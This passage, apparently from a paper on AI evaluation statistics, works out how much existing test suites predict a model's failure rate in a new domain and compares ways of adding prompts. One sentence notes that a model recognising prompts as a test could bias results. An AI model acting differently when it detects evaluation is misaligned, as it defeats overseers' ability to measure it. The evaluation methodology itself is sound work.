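1/(1/P + n), where P = A + (A + V)/k.

P is the variance of the forecast without any target data. For the ten suites it is 0.027, so 1/P is 37. The 2,000 existing prompts therefore provide about as much information about a new domain as 37 prompts from that domain would.

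| Use of extra prompts | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---:|
| No extra prompts | 0.165 |
| 200, spread over the ten old suites | 0.165 |
| 200, as one suite in another domain | 0.164 |
| 200, as ten small suites in other domains | 0.162 |
| 20 from the target domain | 0.133 |
| 200 from the target domain | 0.065 |

If the 200 target prompts also showed a failure rate of 3.4%, the 95% range would narrow from 0–13.5% to about 1.5–6.1%. The beta prior fitted earlier to the same suites carries as much weight as about 23 test results, so 20 prompts from the target domain would remove almost half of its variance on average.

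How much the existing suites tell us about a new domain depends on how much domains differ. If the new domain clearly belonged with suites 1 to 9, for which A is only 0.0013, the existing suites would be as informative as about 500 prompts from the new domain, and testing 20 more would barely change the forecast.

A target sample also reduces a bias that testing in other domains cannot reduce. If rates in new domains are 0.1 higher on the arcsine scale than the old suites imply, 200 target prompts cut the bias to 0.016, because the pooled mean then gets a weight of only 16%. This works only if the sample resembles real use. Prompts that the model recognises as a test could bring the bias back, and 200 versions of one prompt would repeat the problem that Enevoldsen and colleagues had with a single template.

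Adding prompts to the existing suites makes sense when the decision concerns a tested domain. Another 200 prompts for suite 10 would cut the standard error of its estimate from 0.064 to 0.048. Adding domains makes sense when the evaluator can't obtain prompts from the target domain or doesn't yet know what it will be. It also provides more cases for the leave-one-out test, whose results are very uncertain with only ten suites. If the evaluator can list 40 untested uses in advance, 50 varied prompts from each would provide some direct evidence about every use and let the evaluator estimate A from 50 domains instead of ten.
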